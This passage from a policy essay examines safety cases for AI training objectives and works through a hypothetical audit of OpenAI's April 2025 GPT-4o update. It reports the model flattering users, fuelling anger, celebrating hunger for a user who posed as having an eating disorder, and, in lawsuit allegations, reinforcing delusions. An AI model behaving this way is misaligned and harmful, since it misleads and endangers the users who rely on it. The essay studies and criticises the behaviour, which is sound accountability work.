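Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for frontier AI mostly justify releasing a finished system, with little attention to how its developer built it. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that a bird-strike test is only one step. They list a misspecified goal as a recognised hazard and ask whether it counts only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage.

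This criticism is especially important for objectives because, by deployment, the developer has finished training on the reward, and replacing it means paying for another run. Evidence about alternatives is easiest to collect while the developer is still comparing them. A developer that starts its safety case at the end of development will be tempted to defend whatever it has already trained.

The criticism applies less to the debate sketch, in which the training method is the central evidence. Buhl and colleagues also noted in 2024 that in some settings developers write a safety case before they build a system and update it throughout the system's life. But Clymer and colleagues concentrate on deployment and say only that developers could adapt their framework to training decisions.

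An example from Feakins and colleagues shows how easily an objective can go unexamined. To reduce the risk that a model will help someone make weapons, a developer trains it on human feedback, and the person responsible for that risk may then accept that the model has become more sycophantic. That trade may be sensible, but the flattery harms users. The developer should therefore have to show how much flattery the reward adds and why a different reward would not work.

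### Bias and paperwork

The best-known failure of a safety case involved the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. After one crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, Charles Haddon-Cave led the official review. As Hawkins quotes it, the review called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it missed the key dangers. In a speech about the review, Haddon-Cave (2017) blamed a culture of "paper safety", with outsourced work, obscure language, excessive length and a prior assumption that the aircraft was safe.

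The engineer Nancy Leveson makes a more general criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). As Hawkins summarises her work, people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, often starting too late to change the design. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reply that some objections rest on false premises, such as the belief that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern.

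Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a bold statement. The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases, because offshore drilling is dangerous under any rule, and regulators may require safety cases where the danger is greatest. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is also little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

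In the Nimrod review, Haddon-Cave found that the safety case would have saved the aircraft if it had been prepared with proper skill and care. Hawkins's remedy is to look for challenges to each level of the argument before going on to the next. Under this approach, the retailer would first look for misleading replies that score well, and then collect evidence that good replies do. The retailer would still have an interest in the answer, so someone else should look for misleading replies too.

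Clymer and colleagues suggest that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, as if it were on trial. Feakins and colleagues object that Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases and that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. That history matters less here because Haddon-Cave's proposal would have renamed the document, while this one would pay an opponent to attack it. Courts already rely on opponents to expose weak studies, as the workers did in *Albemarle*.

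### Would a risk report be better?

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that companies should focus on publishing risk reports, which present the evidence about risk, including the strongest arguments on both sides and the places where evidence is missing. He argues that asking researchers to show that a model is safe harms their reasoning, particularly when the company would probably release the model anyway.

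Greenblatt considers the objection that favouring risk reports over safety cases removes the burden of proof from developers. If evidence is scarce, a company that has to argue for safety fails, while one that only has to report risks may have little to report. He agrees that developers should bear the burden, but he expects an emphasis on safety cases to produce bad ones and doubts that pointing out their faults would be enough to stop a company. He still wants developers to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly for safety, and perhaps to include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

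Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case already collects evidence of risk throughout development. Good practice does work this way, but the pressure to look safe remains. The objection that nobody would act on a failed case is weaker under a burden-shifting rule, because a retailer that fails to justify its reward has to change it. But having to change it also gives the retailer a stronger reason to hide problems. A filed case should therefore include the evidence against the reward as well as the evidence for it.

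### Justifying the objective before or after harm

The two approaches produce different evidence. Before deployment, the developer can still compare its alternatives, but it has seen few real customers. If a harm does not occur in a trial of 3,000 conversations, the retailer can be 95% confident only that it occurs in fewer than about one conversation in 1,000. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would not appear in 74% of such trials, but the retailer's 100,000 refund conversations a year would include about ten cases of it.

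Waiting is therefore reasonable when the retailer can repay the people it harms. If the harm is irreversible, a full case should come first, perhaps as part of an application for one of the licences Malgieri and Pasquale propose.

Waiting is cheaper. Suppose 100 retailers use similar chatbots, and five of those chatbots have an unsound reward and later draw complaints. Suppose also that a full study costs $50,000 and a short case costs $3,000.

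| Rule | Short cases | Full studies | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full study before deployment | 0 | 100 | $5,000,000 |
| Full study only after harm | 0 | 5 | $250,000 |
| Short case first, full study after harm | 100 | 5 | $550,000 |

The short cases add $300,000. If each unsound reward costs customers $54,000 a year, as in the earlier example, the cases pay for themselves only if they end the harm at those five retailers about 13 months sooner on average. If the developer writes the common part once for $20,000 and each retailer adds its own part for $1,000, the figure falls to about five months. Reusable cases of the kind Barrett and colleagues recommend would therefore greatly affect whether the rule is worth having.

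The developer has little incentive to look for problems under either approach. Before deployment, it wants permission or a quick release, and after a complaint, anything it finds may help the complainant. Complainants have a strong incentive to look, but they lack access to the reward.

### A short case that becomes evidence later

A combined rule could require each deployer to file a short case with a regulator when it puts a system into use. The retailer's case might run to a few pages and cover the use, the intended outcome, the reward and its weights, the evidence for each claim, the alternatives it tried, the limit on harm, and the known defeaters with a plan for testing each. Developers of general-purpose models could reuse some of the rationale that EU law already requires them to document. For low-stakes uses, the regulator would store the cases without approving them and might check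 a random sample.

To keep such documents useful, the Nimrod review recommended cases that are succinct, written in-house, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*. AI adds another danger, because a model can now write a coherent case that nobody at the company understands. Barrett and colleagues propose that decision-makers show they can defend a case without automated help. They have not yet tried their tests, but an auditor could easily ask the manager who signed the retailer's case a few such questions.

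If complainants later showed harm and traced it to the reward, the filed safety case would become the retailer's first evidence at the second step. The retailer would still have the burden of persuasion. It could add data collected since deployment, but could not replace the outcome measure or raise the limit on harm. This would avoid a problem the Supreme Court noticed in *Albemarle*, where the employer commissioned its validation study shortly before the trial. Buhl and colleagues similarly suggested in 2024 that regulators could use a safety case to judge afterwards whether a developer had been negligent.

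Some disputes could then be settled quickly. Suppose the retailer filed a case for training up to 4.2 stars, with a limit of 25 misled customers per thousand, and then deployed the version trained to 4.6 stars, which misled 42 per thousand. The retailer would have trained the model further than its evidence covered and exceeded its own limit. The auditor could order it to return to the earlier version while the parties resolved any remaining disputes.

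The rule also has to give retailers a reason to be honest. If complainants could quote every listed defeater as an admission, retailers would list none. So an auditor should not count a defeater against a retailer that disclosed it and tested it on schedule, but should count one the retailer knew about and left out. A retailer might respond by listing every problem it can imagine, but requiring a test and a date for each would discourage this because every entry would cost money.

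A retailer that filed no safety case could still defend its reward, but only with evidence from a study done after the complaint. The regulator should choose who carries out the study, and the retailer should pay for it. If the evidence were evenly balanced, the retailer would lose.

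## One audit from complaint to verdict: the GPT-4o sycophancy episode

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days because it flattered people too much. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means that a model praises or agrees with its users more than the facts justify. The episode suits a trial audit because OpenAI published what it had rewarded, what it had tested and why it released the update anyway. OpenAI both developed and deployed the model, so it can't say that a supplier has the missing records. No regulator has audited the update under a burden-shifting rule.

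### What the update did to users

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

According to the same account, the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI accepted that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky conduct. This is good evidence that the model's behaviour changed, but OpenAI did not say that the update had injured anyone or how often the model gave harmful replies.

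*The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations. ChatGPT wrote some that celebrated hunger. This shows that the model could give a dangerous reply, but an auditor would also need to know how often it did so and whether the previous version would have done the same.

The experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which tested people's reactions to AI advice about personal conflicts, help connect such replies to harm. In one experiment, when replies did not sound human, sycophancy raised people's belief that they were in the right by 2.1 points on a rating scale and lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by 1.4 points. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 0.6 points higher for quality and were 0.8 points more inclined to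 return to the chatbot. When replies did sound human, sycophancy increased the inclination to return by only about 0.2 points, but its effects on people's judgement of the conflict hardly changed. In another experiment, the effects on feeling right and on willingness to repair the conflict were smaller, at about 1.0 and 0.5 points.

These experiments measured people's intentions, not their later behavior, and did not compare OpenAI's two versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI could make that comparison by giving both versions the same requests for personal advice and having people grade the replies without knowing which version produced them. If the share of sycophantic replies rose from 10% to 15%, about 700 replies from each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

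Serious injuries would be much rarer and harder to detect. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If the update seriously harmed one user in 100,000, that would be 5,000 people in a user base of that size, but a trial with 10,000 users would probably include none of them. The admitted change in behaviour and the experiments therefore give an auditor enough evidence to ask OpenAI for an answer, but not enough to say how many people the update harmed.

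### The rating reward and the other changes

The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. Its other changes included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT use what it knows about a user from earlier conversations. OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably amplified the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory did so generally.

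Changes that are harmless separately can do harm together, as an invented example shows. A user describes a bad business plan, and the model can answer frankly or flatter her. The main reward is 0.80 for the frank reply and 0.65 for the flattering one. Users would give the frank reply a thumbs-up 50% of the time and the flattering one 80% of the time, or 90% if the model remembers enough about them to make its flattery personal. The developer then gives these ratings 30% of the weight in the total reward.

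| Changes to the model | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Memory only | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Rating reward only | 0.71 | 0.695 |
| Rating reward and memory | 0.71 | 0.725 |

Training favours the frank reply until the developer makes both changes. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this.

Title VII's exception for inseparable elements would not apply here, because OpenAI says it often tests small training adjustments independently before combining them. OpenAI could retrain the update leaving out one change at a time (the rating reward, the memory change or the fresher data) and compare each result with the full update. Training each of the four versions three times would take 12 runs. The auditor would first need a complete list of changes, since OpenAI named only some of them.

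The rollback removed every change at once, so it does not isolate the cause either. The emergency change to the system prompt shows only that instructions can partly offset the effects of training.

In its first account, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, calls that explanation "paper thin". OpenAI's second account is more detailed but more cautious, and presents its explanation of the causes as an early assessment.

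OpenAI's admission deserves weight because companies rarely volunteer that their own training caused a problem. But the rating reward was also convenient to blame, since OpenAI could easily remove it. On the published evidence, that reward more likely than not contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI could contest this finding by running the retraining experiment.

### What OpenAI's tests measured

Unlike Duke Power, OpenAI had evidence from before the release. It used four kinds of check:

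| Check | What it covered | What OpenAI reported for this update | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test questions) | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results | Sycophancy |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off | An explicit check for sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly malicious users, with some questions on topics such as suicide and health | No separate results | Much of the harm the model could do to users who meant no harm |
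| A/B tests (giving some users the new version and comparing) | Ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it | Whether the replies they liked were good for them |

The A/B tests are the company's best evidence, but they do little to justify the reward. OpenAI trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up, then counted thumbs-up ratings to see whether the model was better. A successful A/B test could mean that the replies had become more useful or merely more flattering. Preferences and patterns of use have a similar weakness, because people in the 2025 experiments rated sycophantic replies more highly and were more inclined to come back.

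OpenAI defended the rating signal by saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. This is plausible only for replies the model wrote before it was trained on ratings.

OpenAI already had a better standard in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. The company therefore cannot argue that it had simply chosen agreeableness as its goal. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy.

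The expert testers came closest to detecting the problem, and OpenAI overruled them because other results were good. Suppose one update in ten is seriously sycophantic, and users like those updates as often as they like sound ones. A good A/B test result then leaves the chance of serious sycophancy at 10%. If experts complain about half of the sycophantic updates and a tenth of the sound ones, a complaint raises that chance to about 36%. Delaying the release would then be the better choice if releasing a sycophantic update did more than 1.8 times as much damage as delaying a sound one. These numbers are invented, but a vague expert complaint can outweigh a precise A/B test when the test measures whether users like an update and not whether it is sycophantic.

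A proper check would have taken little work. If two people each spent ten minutes on every one of the 1,400 replies needed to compare the versions, the check would take about 470 hours in total. OpenAI had released only five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, so it could have run one such check for each.

### The alternatives

The simplest alternative was the previous version. It was clearly available, since OpenAI restored it in about a day, but restoring it also gave up whatever the update had improved. A fairer comparison would be the same update with the rating reward removed or given less weight. OpenAI has not published results for either.

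In its first account, OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also planned to change its training methods and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than an instant rating if users eventually discover that the advice was bad. But if a chatbot persuades a man that he was right to stop speaking to his brother, he may remain satisfied for years. The developer would still need someone other than the user to judge a sample of the advice.

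OpenAI could also train on thumbs-down ratings of factual answers, which often identify errors, and leave out thumbs-up ratings of personal advice, which may reward agreement. It could then test whether the model kept most of the benefit with less sycophancy.

OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy evaluations, to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good, and to consider a trial stage for volunteers. These procedural changes may detect a bad reward, but they are not alternative objectives, so they would not satisfy a complainant's duty to identify one.

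An auditor should be careful about using such repairs as proof that OpenAI was at fault in April. If every improvement counted as an admission of fault, companies would have a reason to delay repairs. The repairs do show what was feasible, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it could not have tested for sycophancy before the release.

### What an auditor would still have to ask for

OpenAI's accounts are unusually informative, but they contain no weights, sample sizes or error rates. An auditor would need at least the following:

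| Matter | On record | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | The model became noticeably more sycophantic | How often each version gave sycophantic and dangerous replies to the same messages |
| Reward | OpenAI added ratings, and the changes together weakened the main reward | What the main reward measured, the weights before and after, and the reward code and models |
| Cause | Several changes may have combined | The full list of changes, and results from retraining without each one |
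| Validity | Users liked the update in A/B tests | The number of users, the length of the tests, and independent judgements of the replies |
| Warnings | Some experts thought the model felt off | Their notes, and the reasons OpenAI recorded for overruling them |
| Alternatives | OpenAI restored the old version and announced changes | Which other rewards and weights it tried before the release, with results |

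The auditor should begin with the conversations from the A/B tests, if OpenAI kept them and users' privacy can be protected. Graders could check them for sycophancy, which would show whether OpenAI had the evidence before release without recognising it. The retraining experiment would take longer, but it is the best item on the list for establishing how much the ratings were to blame.

### Three verdicts on the same evidence

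If a rational purpose is enough, OpenAI wins. It had a sensible reason to think that ratings contain information about quality, and its tests gave it some support. Proof that the update became sycophantic would not change this, since a reasonable plan can go wrong. The complainant would need something like an internal memo showing that OpenAI added the ratings to make users dependent, or that it knew the ratings had no connection with useful replies. The complainant could also propose a less harmful alternative, but under the Justice Department's reading, would have to show that it works equally well and that OpenAI refused it.

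If OpenAI must demonstrate validity and the auditor accepts the evidence of harm and cause, OpenAI loses on the public record. It has to show that training on ratings at the chosen weight served its users, but it has shown only that they liked the result. The verdict would change if retraining without the ratings produced an equally sycophantic model, because the complainant would then have blamed the wrong practice. It might also change if graders found that the sycophancy was rare and mild, or that the reward brought benefits large enough to outweigh it.

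The verdict would also cover only the rating reward at the weight OpenAI used in this update, so OpenAI could try again with a lower weight and better evidence. Ratings might be valid for training on coding questions but not on questions about a marriage.

The verdict against OpenAI is clearer if it owed a safety case before release. It knew of the risk, had no specific release test for it, and had an unresolved complaint from its own experts. A safety case should have listed sycophancy as a reason its argument might fail and set a limit for it. Only a document from before April 24 that did this, with results below the limit, would change the verdict. Such a document is unlikely to exist, because OpenAI has said it had no specific release evaluation for sycophancy.

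| Standard | Verdict | Missing fact most likely to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational purpose | OpenAI wins | Proof of an illegitimate purpose |
| Demonstrated validity | OpenAI loses | Retraining shows that the ratings did not contribute |
| Safety case before release | OpenAI loses | A sycophancy test, passed before release |

The retraining experiment could clear OpenAI under the validity standard but would not help it under the safety-case standard. If the ratings turned out to be harmless, OpenAI would still have released a sycophantic model without checking for sycophancy. Likewise, a finding that the update hurt nobody could end an audit that begins with a complaint, but it would not supply the safety case that OpenAI lacked at release.

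The standards also differ in what they could have prevented. Under the rational-purpose standard, OpenAI could have left the update in place. An audit for validity might have led to an order to withdraw it, but almost certainly not within the four days OpenAI took to act on its own. Only a requirement that applied before release could have protected the people who used the model that weekend. An audit after release would be more useful for a fault that users do not notice and that the company faces no public pressure to correct.

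### What the lawsuits allege

Many people have since sued OpenAI over GPT-4o, but the best-known complaints are not mainly about the April update. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the parents of Adam Raine, alleges that OpenAI designed GPT-4o with "heightened sycophancy", persistent memory and other features that foster dependence. Raine died by suicide at 16 on April 11, 2025, which was 13 days before OpenAI began releasing the update. The complaint also blames changes to the model's instructions on self-harm, which are separate from any reward.

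Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a man with bipolar disorder who attempted suicide in March 2025. It alleges that GPT-4o had encouraged his belief that he was Jesus Christ. The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that the model "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". But OpenAI was describing an update it released about four weeks after these events, so the admission is weak evidence about the version Lines used.

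Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges harm that came after the rollback. Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman, says ChatGPT convinced him in May 2025 that he had made a revolutionary mathematical discovery. According to the complaint, he spent more than 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days and asked it for a reality check over 50 times. The complaint mentions the April update but argues that withdrawing it did not prevent what happened to him.

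If these allegations are true, the version that OpenAI restored may also have been too sycophantic. An audit that used that version as its baseline would find that the April update made things worse and that the rollback solved the problem, without testing whether the older model was acceptable. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* likewise says that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions before the update. The families object to the design of GPT-4o as a whole, so the retraining experiment for April would not decide their cases. The families would need a similar experiment on the rewards used for earlier versions.

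Fortune (2025) reported on seven other suits alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes separate suits that eight state attorneys general filed on October 14, 2026. Their main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, but they also cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence. If the states proved this, it could count as an illegitimate purpose, and OpenAI would then lose even under the most lenient standard.

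### What the courts have decided

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether GPT-4o's sycophancy was a design defect. The decisions so far concern procedure. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists Brooks's case. The group had grown to 33 cases by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

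In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg made a procedural ruling in a case over two deaths. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that he refused to dismiss or pause the case because parallel state proceedings would not resolve all of its claims. Courthouse News adds that he accused OpenAI of repeatedly misstating the law. He was criticizing OpenAI's argument for stopping the case, not its design of the model.

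The California cases may first depend on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Focal News reports that OpenAI calls it a service, which would put it outside product liability law. The families, according to the same report, say that design choices such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety are product defects. If the court treats ChatGPT as a product and applies *Barker*, OpenAI would have to justify the design once a family proved that it caused an injury. The company might then have to produce much of what an auditor would ask for, including its evidence for the rewards. If the court decides ChatGPT is a service, the families would have to rely on claims such as negligence, which would ordinarily require them to prove that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care.
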